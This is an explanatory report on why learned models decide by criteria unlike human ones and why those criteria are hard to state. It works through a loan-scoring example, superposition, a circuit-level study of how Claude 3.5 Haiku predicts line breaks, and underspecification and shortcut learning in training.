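# Why learned models decide by criteria unlike human ones, and why those criteria are hard to state

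## What would it mean to state a model's decision criterion?

In machine learning, people supply examples and an algorithm works out a procedure from them. The resulting computer program, called a model, takes in numbers and returns an output, such as a price, a diagnosis, the next word of a text, or a yes or no to a loan. Banks, hospitals and phone companies use models to make decisions about people, who often ask what the decision was based on. For many models, nobody can tell them, including the engineers who built the model and can look up every number inside it.

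People give two reasons for this and often conflate them. One is that models decide on grounds unlike those a person would use. The other is that the grounds, human-like or not, are too complicated for any statement a reader could follow. Both are claims about a model's decision criterion, meaning whatever in the model determines which inputs get which output, whether or not anyone can state it. People have decision criteria in the same sense. Either claim is hard to judge without some idea of what a successful statement would look like, and a loan decision is simple enough to serve as an example.

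### One loan decision, three ways

Suppose a lender has three input variables for each applicant: yearly income, debt as a percentage of that income, and the number of late payments in the past two years. The oldest way to decide is for a manager to write a rule by hand, such as "approve anyone who earns at least €30,000, owes less than 40% of a year's income and has at most one late payment". The written rule is both the criterion and the statement of it.

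The second way is a weighted sum. With invented figures, it might look like this:

score = −1 + 0.05 × income (in thousands of euros) − 0.04 × debt (in percent) − 0.8 × late payments

The lender approves if the score is above zero. Someone who earns €40,000, owes 20% of that and has never paid late scores 0.2 and gets the loan. One late payment would lower the score to −0.6. The four numbers in the formula are its parameters, and the three that multiply an input are also called weights.

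These parameters come from training, not from a manager. Training starts with records of old loans, each listing the applicant's input variables and whether the loan was repaid. A loss function turns the model's error on each record into a number. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, the score s is first converted to a probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss is −ln p if the borrower repaid and −ln(1 − p) if not. A score of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.55, so the loss is 0.60 for a borrower who repaid and 0.80 for one who defaulted. A score of 3 followed by a default gives a much larger loss, about 3.05. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all the old loans, and the lender then checks the finished model on loans not used in training. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018), the American credit-scoring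 company FICO trains its models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

A neural network can keep the same loss and the same records. What changes is the formula. Take a small network with twenty input variables, which feed a layer of 32 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. A second layer of 32 units does the same with the outputs of the first, and a last weighted sum gives the score:

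score = c + v · max(0, b₂ + W₂ · max(0, b₁ + W₁x))

Here x is the list of twenty inputs; W₁, W₂ and v hold the weights; and b₁, b₂ and c are constants like the −1 above. The weights and constants total 1,761 parameters, far fewer than the billions in the large language models behind chatbots.

### A complete formula that explains little

The formula and its 1,761 numbers give the lender a complete statement of the network's criterion. Anyone with a calculator could use it to work out the decision for any applicant in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to learn anything else from it.

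In the weighted sum, each parameter means something by itself because, as Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability*, the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output. A late payment lowers the score by 0.8 points and €1,000 of income raises it by 0.05, so for every applicant one late payment cancels €16,000 of income. In the network, units switch on and off depending on all the other inputs, so an extra €1,000 may help one applicant and hurt another, and no single weight determines which. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) describe the result in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Researchers have all the weights of a trained network and can inspect any step of its computation, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how the processing works.

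The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, faced the same problem in a credit case. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the court ruled in paragraph 59 that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

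Even a reader given a network's full formula may misstate what its parts mean. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic, every weight of small image-classifying networks with about 125,000 parameters each, as plain text and with no tools. The model got local arithmetic right, and in a network trained on ten classes of photographs it found the pattern of weights that separates vehicles from animals. It was worse at identifying what the networks' features and outputs represented. Given a network that classified satellite images of land with 99.57% accuracy, it described animal photographs instead, and it gave the name "frog" to an output favoured by a feature that responds most to trees. These were mostly single runs with one model, so they show how such a reading can fail but not how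 often.

In a second experiment from the same month, by contrast, language models did recover the criterion from the formula. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that plays the arcade game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, had planned a strategy and written the network's weights directly, without training. Two language models then independently turned the weights back into short programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two of the network's units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. For networks trained in the ordinary way on new games, Astra recovered where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the game works, such as which action hits the mole in Whac-A-Mole.

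The comparison is imperfect because the models that recovered the programs could use code to analyse the weights, while Astra read the trained networks without it. It still suggests that a long list of weights is not an obstacle in itself. A plan can be recovered from a formula that was written to carry it out, but training does not start from a plan.

### Four tests for a useful statement

A statement of a criterion therefore needs more than completeness to be useful. It must give the same decisions as the model, be short, use terms the reader understands, and let the reader predict what the model will do with new cases. Most of the difficulty arises because a statement can pass some of these tests and fail others.

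Any claim that a stated criterion agrees with a model applies to some range of inputs. Goworek and colleagues found that the rules behind a Breakout network written by Claude Opus 5.5 were exact for boards that can occur in play, but not for impossible ones. That would be enough for a lender if the range covered everyone who might apply.

Lipton's strict kind of transparency, simulatability, suggests how short a statement of the criterion should be. It requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that the disagreement spans only a few orders of magnitude. Some tasks allow a very short statement. Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. No such list exists for Go, where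 the rules left out of any short list still matter a good deal, so shortening the statement always reduces its agreement with the model's decisions.

The test of terms applies to inputs as well as parameters. If the lender buys a variable labelled only "segment 14", knowing that its weight is 0.3 doesn't help a reader understand the criterion. Familiar terms can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a weighted sum for flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age. Räz accepts the example but counts it as a problem with learning about the world from the model. The reader can still know exactly what the formula does with a vaccinated patient, which is the understanding that stating a criterion requires.

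For prediction, Räz takes two signs of understanding from the philosophy of science: a person can answer what-if questions, and can anticipate roughly how the output will change without calculating it. Running the formula on a computer and reading off the result does not count, since a person can do that without understanding it.

The loan models give the following results. The last two rows are statements someone might offer about the network.

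| Statement | Same decisions | Short | Terms understood | Predicts new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handwritten rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum of 3 inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum of 500 inputs | Yes | No | If every input has a plain meaning | One change at a time; whole cases only by calculation |
| The network's full formula | Yes | No | Inputs perhaps, parameters no | Only by calculation |
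| "It approves people who earn over €35,000 and never paid late" (suppose this matches 90% of decisions) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| "It approves people who look likely to repay" | No way to check | Yes | Apparently | No |

The 500-input row is there to question the common view that weighted sums are clear and networks are obscure. Lipton argues that a weighted sum with enough inputs, or a decision tree with enough branches, can be less transparent than a compact network. Räz agrees that models of every kind become harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows.

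Many real explanations look like the 90% rule, but the reader does not know which 10% of cases the rule gets wrong. The rule may be good enough if the errors are random, but if they fall on the self-employed, it hides what a regulator would look for. The last row restates what the lender trained the network to do and does not explain how the network tells one applicant from another.

The four tests measure whether someone has stated the criterion, so a statement may do well on all of them and still not improve anyone's decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of inputs and in whether their workings were visible. People who saw a model with few inputs and visible workings were better at predicting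 its outputs, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. Visible workings also made people worse at catching a model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

A refused loan applicant may fail to learn the lender's criterion for reasons that have little to do with whether it can be stated. The sociologist Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three kinds of opacity, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state, as when the lender guards its formula from competitors. The second is lack of technical skill, as when the lender publishes the code but the applicant cannot read it. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and what *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes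 Burrell as calling "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Optimising in many dimensions means, roughly, that training adjusts a great many numbers at once, none of which has to match a concept a person has.

Burrell separated the three because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts this reasoning for AI governance. Disclosure can remedy secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for missing skill. Neither resolves the mismatch, which remains even when a trained engineer can inspect the whole network. This report deals with that mismatch from here on.

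### Unlike ours, or hard to state

The mismatch contains two claims, which Selbst and Barocas (2018) separated in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* while extending Burrell's scheme to credit law. They call a model inscrutable if it defies understanding even when someone can inspect it directly, and nonintuitive if its rules rest on statistical relationships that defy intuition even when a reader can follow them. Inscrutability is close to "hard to state". Nonintuitiveness is stricter than "unlike human criteria" because it covers only relationships that people cannot reason about intuitively, whereas a criterion can be unlike ours and still make sense once someone explains it.

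A criterion can be unlike ours and still be easy to state. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. That part of its criterion can be stated in one sentence, yet no doctor would assume that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk.

A criterion can also be like ours and still be hard to state. Imagine a network that copies a veteran loan officer so well that it weighs every circumstance of an applicant exactly as she does. Its criterion is like hers, but the only complete statement we have of it is still 1,761 numbers. She may not be able to give a shorter one, since human experts often have trouble stating their own criteria. Lillicrap and Kording note that people have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, largely without success,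 even though people already had the skill.

How easily a network's criterion can be stated is therefore no evidence of how closely it resembles a human one. To find out whether a model decides as people do, researchers can give both the same cases and compare their decisions without stating either criterion, though agreement on those cases doesn't show that they would agree on others. To find out whether a criterion is hard to state, someone has to try to state it and check the result against the four tests.

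## How does a network turn a decision into a region of space?

The lender's network takes in twenty numbers about each applicant. These numbers can serve as coordinates, like latitude and longitude on a map, so each possible applicant is a point in a twenty-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space, but lengths, angles and flat surfaces follow the same formulas there as in two or three dimensions. The network's decisions divide this space into a region where the answer is yes and a region where it is no, and the surface between them is the decision boundary.

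The three-input weighted sum produces the simplest kind of boundary. For applicants with no late payments, the score is −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt, which is zero when income equals 20 + 0.8 × debt. On a chart with debt along the bottom and income up the side, this is a straight line, and the lender approves everyone above it. Someone who owes 20% of a year's income needs to earn more than €36,000. One late payment shifts the line up by €16,000 without tilting it. If late payments get their own axis, the line becomes a plane. With more inputs it becomes a hyperplane, the general name for a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. The weights determine its tilt, and the constant its position.

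### From the input to the highest score

Each of the two layers in the lender's network turns an applicant into a list of 32 numbers, called a representation. That list is also a point in a 32-dimensional space whose axes have no names like "income" or "debt". The final weighted sum defines a hyperplane through the second layer's space, with the applicants who get loans on one side and those who don't on the other. Specifying this hyperplane takes only 33 of the network's 1,761 parameters.

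Many models choose among more than two outputs. Suppose the lender adds a third option, sending the case to a human officer. The network then computes a score for each option, using a different weighted sum of the same representation, and picks the option with the highest score. The boundary between any two options lies where the difference between their scores is zero. That difference is itself a weighted sum, so the boundary is flat too. Each option therefore has a region with flat sides, which may extend forever in some directions.

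Language models do the same with far more options. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, put the number of tokens at more than fifty thousand and the length of the representation at a few thousand numbers at most. Finding the likeliest next token therefore means finding which of some fifty thousand flat-sided regions the point has landed in. (Chatbots often pick at random among the high scorers, but the scores come from the same step.)

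### Bending the space before cutting it

If the last step only makes flat cuts, the earlier layers have to move the points to where flat cuts can separate them. A simple example is a hallway light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. With 1 for up and 0 for down, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square. The light should be on at (1,0) and (0,1), and off at (0,0) and (1,1).

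No straight line separates the "on" corners from the "off" corners. The point halfway between the two "on" corners is (½, ½), and so is the point halfway between the two "off" corners. If a line had both "on" corners on its left and both "off" corners on its right, that point would have to be on both sides, which is impossible. So no weighted sum of the two inputs can control the light.

One layer of two units is enough to fix this:

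h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

| Switches (x1, x2) | Representation (h1, h2) | h1 − 2·h2 | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | Off |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | On |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | On |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | Off |

The first unit counts the switches that are up, and the second responds only when both are. In the new space, the line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5 separates "on" from "off". Both "on" corners map to the same point, which discards the irrelevant detail of which switch is up, and (1,1) maps to the "off" side of the line.

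If the switches can stop partway, we can see what this line looks like in the input space by sliding a point across the square from (0,0) to (1,1). In the new space, the point moves along the h1 axis to (1,0), then turns and moves diagonally to (2,1). This bent path crosses the straight line at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). In the square, those crossings correspond to the parallel lines x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1.5, and the light is on between them. Similarly, if you fold a sheet of paper, make one straight cut and unfold it, you may find several cuts, and more folds make the pattern more elaborate.

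Larger networks do this many times. Each unit in the lender's first layer has its own hyperplane in the space of applicants, and is active on one side of it and zero on the other. For applicants who activate the same units in both layers, the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the twenty inputs, so the decision boundary among them is flat. Where a unit switches on or off, the weights in that sum change and the boundary bends, so an extra €1,000 can help one applicant and hurt another. In principle, 32 hyperplanes can cut a twenty-dimensional space into about 4.06 billion pieces, and the second layer can cut those further, though the lender's applicants would fall in only a tiny share of them.

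A bent boundary can still be easy to state. The band in the square has an odd shape, but "exactly one switch is up" describes it completely, because the representation tracks something we have words for. It is often unclear what a trained network's representation tracks, partly because the representation has so many dimensions.

### Why there is room for so many features

A feature is a property of the input that is represented in the space, often as a direction. The further a point lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. The next layer can read the feature with a weighted sum whose weights point the same way. If two features have directions at right angles, changing one doesn't affect the reading of the other. At other angles the readings interfere, in proportion to the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite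 directions.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to one another. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists a width of 4,096 for several well-known language models, including the smallest Llama 2, and 12,288 for GPT-3. If features needed exact right angles, each model could represent only as many features as it has dimensions. Many more directions fit if the angles between them only need to be close to right angles.

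Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If we take one direction as the first axis, the cosine between it and a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, with either sign. In three dimensions that is 0.58, which is far from perpendicular. It is 0.036 in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, and 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

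Because these numbers are so small, many directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose we allow any cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, or angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, on average fewer than one of the roughly five billion pairs falls outside that range. Nobody knows the largest number of directions that would fit. For 768 dimensions and the same tolerance, Luisto uses the surface area of a sphere to calculate a ceiling above 10^134, but calls it useless in practice because the numbers that seem achievable are between a thousand and a hundred thousand, which is still more than the number of dimensions.

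Networks store more features than they have dimensions, at least when training rewards it. This is called superposition, and it causes some interference between features. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) were trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When features were often present together, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were rarer, the networks stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and when they were rarer still, the networks stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

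The pentagon also shows how features can interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If the features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon and only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. If the network then subtracts 0.31 from each reading and replaces negative results with zero, as a unit does, only A is left. But if A and C are both present at strength 1, they each read 0.19, while B reads 0.62. After the same subtraction, only B is left, even though the features present were A and C. This error matters little if A and C rarely occur together.

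It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. Liu and colleagues looked at the final step of four families of openly available language models, where each token has its own direction. They found many more directions than dimensions, and the average squared cosine between them shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as it would for evenly spread directions. Luisto looked at the vectors with which models first encode each token and found that these are far from evenly spread. Their average cosine was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, an older language model, whereas random directions would average zero. He suggests that a word's vector is usually a mixture of several features, so words that share features point in similar directions. If he is right, Liu and colleagues' choice to treat each token as a single feature is a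 rough simplification.

Because of superposition, a reader can't interpret a representation by working out what each coordinate tracks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's way around this. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the outputs of parts of the original model from a large dictionary of features, with a penalty for using many at once. For one of Anthropic's language models, the dictionary had 30 million features, but only about a hundred were active on any given token. From the active features, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each one contributed to later features and to the output. The second network may work differently from the original model, so they check the graph by pushing the original model's representation along a feature's direction and seeing whether the predicted changes follow.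 They generally did, with some deviations.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often come in lines of limited width. A language model trained on such text has to predict where the lines break, because line breaks are tokens too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, makes this decision, from input to output.

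In the researchers' main example, lines hold at most 50 characters. The last line ends in "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make it 51, so the line has to break before that word. In a similar passage about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. Haiku receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters a token has or where the page ends. It has to compute how full the line is, how wide lines are in this document, how much room remains and how long the next word will be. When the researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku adapted to every width by about the third line.

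Haiku represents the count of characters so far as a position along a curve. The researchers averaged Haiku's representations in an early layer over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 points, one for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between these points, which form a twisting curve a bit like a coiled spring. A curve like this, along which a quantity varies, is a one-dimensional manifold. Ten features from a dictionary are each active along one stretch of the curve. One is active when the count is between about 35 and 55, for instance, and another when it is between about 45 and 65.

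A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while all the points stay about equally far from the centre. On a straight line, 150 positions would be either too close together to tell apart reliably or spread over an enormous range, which causes trouble elsewhere in the network. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. A simple weighted sum can still read the count from the curved representation quite well.

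This curve is built mostly by attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. An attention head multiplies the current token's representation by one table of learned weights and each earlier token's by another, compares the results, and copies most from the tokens that match best. Five heads in the first layer produce a rough count of the characters on the line. Each head copies mainly from the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts to the tokens after the break. How far it has shifted gives an estimate of the number of tokens on the line. The head counts about four characters per token, then corrects the estimate up if the tokens are long or down if they are short. The heads shift at different points in the line, so their sum is more precise than any one of them. Heads in the second layer refine the count further.

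Other heads then compare the count with the width of the line. Haiku stores the width at the line-break tokens, on a separate but similar curve. In the representation, the two curves barely align, with a cosine of at most about 0.25 between matching points. Gurnee and colleagues describe "boundary heads", whose learned weights rotate one curve against the other so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. For example, a count of 46 might align with a width of 50. A boundary head therefore copies strongly from the last line break when the line is nearly full, and the same rotation works for any width. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is about the same for both. Haiku adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum traces a new curve for the number of characters remaining.

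Features about a third of the way through the model respond to the approaching end of the line, whatever word comes next. Late in the model, other features respond only if the likely next word is too long for the space left on the line.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, roughly like the axes of a chart. The word fits if the number of characters remaining is at least as large as its length, so one flat cut along the chart's diagonal separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. As with the light switches, the earlier layers have arranged the points so that a single cut is enough.

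Gurnee and colleagues calculated this cut from averages in three dimensions and then tested it on real text, where it had an AUC of 0.91. This means that the cut ranks a randomly chosen place where a line break was correct above a randomly chosen place where it was not 91% of the time. Part of the shortfall arises because the test used the word that actually followed, while Haiku had to predict it. The researchers also think the real decision must involve more than this cut, since many words are several tokens long.

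### Tests of the account

A count can be readable from a model's representation without affecting its output. To test whether Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues set the part of the representation that carries it to zero in one early layer. Haiku's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and barely changed anywhere else. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random dimensions.

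A second experiment replaced the count instead of deleting it. At the end of the aluminum passage, the researchers replaced the average vector for the true count, 42, with the average vector for another count. They did this in three early layers and left everything outside the six dimensions unchanged. This changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. Swapping the number of characters remaining, in just two dimensions, also changed the prediction. I would expect a description that merely sounded right to fail this kind of test.

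The third experiment came from examining what else the counting heads do. In a git diff, a format programmers use to list the changes to a file, the characters "@@" mark the start of a changed passage. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@" in such text, where it makes sense to start counting from there. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. The insertion drew some of the heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break.

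They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs disrupted the prediction much more, and most of those looked like code or separators. The more a pair drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction.

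The researchers also don't know whether Haiku takes the width from the longest line so far or from some average of recent ones, or how it handles uncertainty about its count. They first tried to find the mechanism without a dictionary of features, but failed because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the count and the width.

### What a person does instead

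Someone writing a birthday card can see whether the next word will fit on the line, without counting characters and hardly noticing the decision. Haiku can't see the edge, so it estimates how many characters are on the current line from the lengths of the tokens, estimates the line width from earlier lines, and compares the remaining space with the length of the next word.

A person and Haiku can both be said to follow the short, familiar rule "start a new line if the next word doesn't fit". But for Haiku, the rule holds only over a certain range of text. A stray "@@" doesn't change how much room is left on the line, so a person would have no reason to break it differently, but Haiku may. The rule also doesn't identify which characters will cause trouble, so we have to learn that from the mechanism.

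Gurnee and colleagues compare the counting features to place cells, brain cells in mice that are active when the animal is at a particular spot. Features for larger counts also cover wider ranges, as do the brain's responses to larger numbers. The researchers find a suggestive parallel between the model's error with "@@" and the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. They don't claim that the two errors have the same cause.

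Haiku is also a single model, and its weights are not public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights, using text wrapped at 150 characters. In the stronger models, the average representations for different counts again formed a smooth curve. Most of the curve lay in three dimensions, compared with six in Haiku, and it was clearest in somewhat later layers. T-Tech ran no interventions, so these results show that the count can be read from the models' representations, but not that the models use it.

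Not every model had learned to break lines well. Google's Gemma 2 models predicted between 71% and 78% of the line breaks correctly, but the largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7%. Pythia-410m, a much smaller model than that GPT-2, got 63.8%. T-Tech attributes these differences more to the training text, particularly how much wrapped text it contained, than to model size. The comparison fits that explanation, but only training the same model on different text would settle it.

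## Why does training settle on criteria that people would not choose?

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned in training to track line length with a coiled curve. Nobody at Anthropic chose this, and training has no step where anyone decides which properties of the input should count. What a model ends up using depends on the loss, how training searches for good weights, what the data happen to contain, and what the model receives as input. Each of these can lead to a criterion that no person would have picked.

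### Many criteria fit the same data

The loss depends only on a model's outputs, not on how the model arrived at them. Two formulas that give the same outputs on the lender's old loans therefore have the same loss, even if one relies on income and the other on postcode.

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime give very different accounts of it. With 30 input variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a weighted sum. Usually many of the resulting formulas come within 1% of the lowest error, and each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He used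 the effect to argue against colleagues who read a fitted formula as a description of how the data arose. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that if many different models fit equally well, the fit can't be used to tell which one generated the data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used this to explain why models fail in use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The first weeks of data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3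 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. In the researchers' simulation, the starting guess for D determined which pair of values training found.

In a second example, which uses real data, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from a weighted sum of genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each formula could use a different variant from the same group. The formulas did about equally well on new British patients. Their accuracy varied far more on patients from other backgrounds, and a formula's rank on the British patients was only weakly correlated with its rank on the others (0.135).

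The same thing happens with large neural networks. Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same photographs with different random seeds. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, at 75.9% give or take 0.11 points. Across image, text and medical models, copies that nearly tied on ordinary tests performed differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal what a model relies on. A calculation for a simplified network suggests why ordinary tests miss these differences. Two copies with different random first layers make the same average error, but a small, well-chosen shift of all the inputs can triple one copy's error and hardly affect the other's. In a space with thousands of dimensions, each copy can be sensitive to changes in directions that the test data don't cover.

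Underspecification explains why training need not arrive at a human-like criterion, but another factor is needed to explain why training would tend to miss one. A criterion that people would accept may well be among the equally good ones, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that steering training towards better criteria need not reduce accuracy.

### Gradient descent learns some features sooner

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The model therefore first learns the features that lower the loss quickly, whether or not they are the most reliable.

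Suppose the lender's records contain only two features. Let y be +1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted. The core feature measures whether the borrower could afford the loan, and it equals y in every record. The shortcut encodes which branch made the loan. It equals 5y in 95% of records and −5y in the rest. The model's score is

score = a × core + b × shortcut

and the lender predicts repayment if the score is above zero. A person who saw these records would ignore the branch, because the core feature is always right.

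Both weights start at zero. If the loss is half the squared difference between the score and y, each step changes a weight by a small fixed rate, here 0.01, times the average of (y − score) × feature. At the start all scores are zero, so this is just the average of y × feature. For the core feature, that average is 1. For the shortcut, it is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5. The first step therefore gives a = 0.01 and b = 0.045, a ratio of 1 to 4.5. A borrower who repaid but whose two features disagree scores 0.01 − 5 × 0.045 = −0.215, which is wrong. The same happens in every record where the features disagree, so the model is right in exactly 95% of cases. (The logistic loss used for the lender's earlier formula would halve both weights after this step and leave their ratio unchanged.)

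The shortcut gets ahead because its scale makes its average five times as large as the core feature's, and its unreliability lowers that average only from 5 to 4.5. The table shows how the scores for a borrower who repaid change as training continues.

| Steps | Weight on core | Weight on shortcut | Score if features agree | Score if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.24 | −0.22 |
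| 20 | 0.067 | 0.169 | 0.91 | −0.78 |
| 300 | 0.443 | 0.101 | 0.95 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.846 | 0.028 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

By step 20 the model fits the common cases well and is confidently wrong about the others. Those few large errors then make up most of the remaining loss, and they slowly shift weight to the core feature. At step 333 the model gets those cases right, and if training continued forever the weights would reach 1 and 0. Longer training corrects the criterion here because the records contain exceptions to the shortcut and the core feature predicts them perfectly.

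### When longer training doesn't help

The simplest obstacle is that training may stop too soon. In the example, accuracy on both old and new loans stays at exactly 95% for the first 332 steps. A lender who ended training once accuracy stopped rising would keep the branch rule.

Training also can't correct a shortcut that has no exceptions in the records. Suppose the branch matched repayment every time. Any weights with a + 5b = 1 would then give zero loss, and gradient descent from zero would reach a = 0.04 and b = 0.19. A new borrower whose features disagree would get a score with the wrong sign and a magnitude of 0.92. This is underspecification again, because many pairs of weights fit the records equally well and gradient descent reaches a pair that relies mostly on the branch.

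The third obstacle is noise. Suppose the lender measures both features with a random error of standard deviation 0.5. The core feature alone would still be right 97.7% of the time, more often than the branch. But the weights that minimise the squared error are now 0.44 for the core feature and 0.10 for the branch, and the model gets about 60% of the cases where the two disagree wrong, however long training lasts. The core feature needs a weight of 1 to produce a score of 1 by itself, which adds all of its measurement error to the score. The branch needs a weight of only 0.2, which adds a fifth of its error.

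*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) generalises both the head start and the effect of noise. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input would change the output for another. From the kernel, researchers can calculate a set of patterns across the data, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently of one another. Each pattern's eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns it. In the two-feature example there are two patterns, and the faster one, with an eigenvalue of 25.8, weights the shortcut 5.5 times as heavily as the core feature. The other has an eigenvalue of 0.18, so the model learns it about 140 times more slowly, and the correction happens only as the model learns this second pattern.

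In the example, the shortcut is easy to learn because its values are large. Lim and colleagues study shortcuts that are easy to learn because most of the training examples share them. They prove that in networks without the max(0, …) step, trained on clustered data, directions towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. If the examples within each cluster vary, these directions also keep more influence after training has finished. With almost no variation, cluster size no longer matters by the end of training, just as the branch stops mattering when the lender measures both features exactly.

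Earlier researchers had attributed shortcuts largely to the logistic loss, which keeps pushing training examples further from the decision boundary even after the model classifies them correctly. Lim and colleagues show that a model can still rely on the shortcut when a strong penalty on large outputs stops this. They also tested ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of water and land birds in which 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water. Labels based on the shortcut matched the fast-learned patterns more closely than the true labels did, although they were less accurate. The proofs cover only linear networks and idealised clusters, and the researchers found that a strong shortcut can keep their measure from detecting a weaker one.

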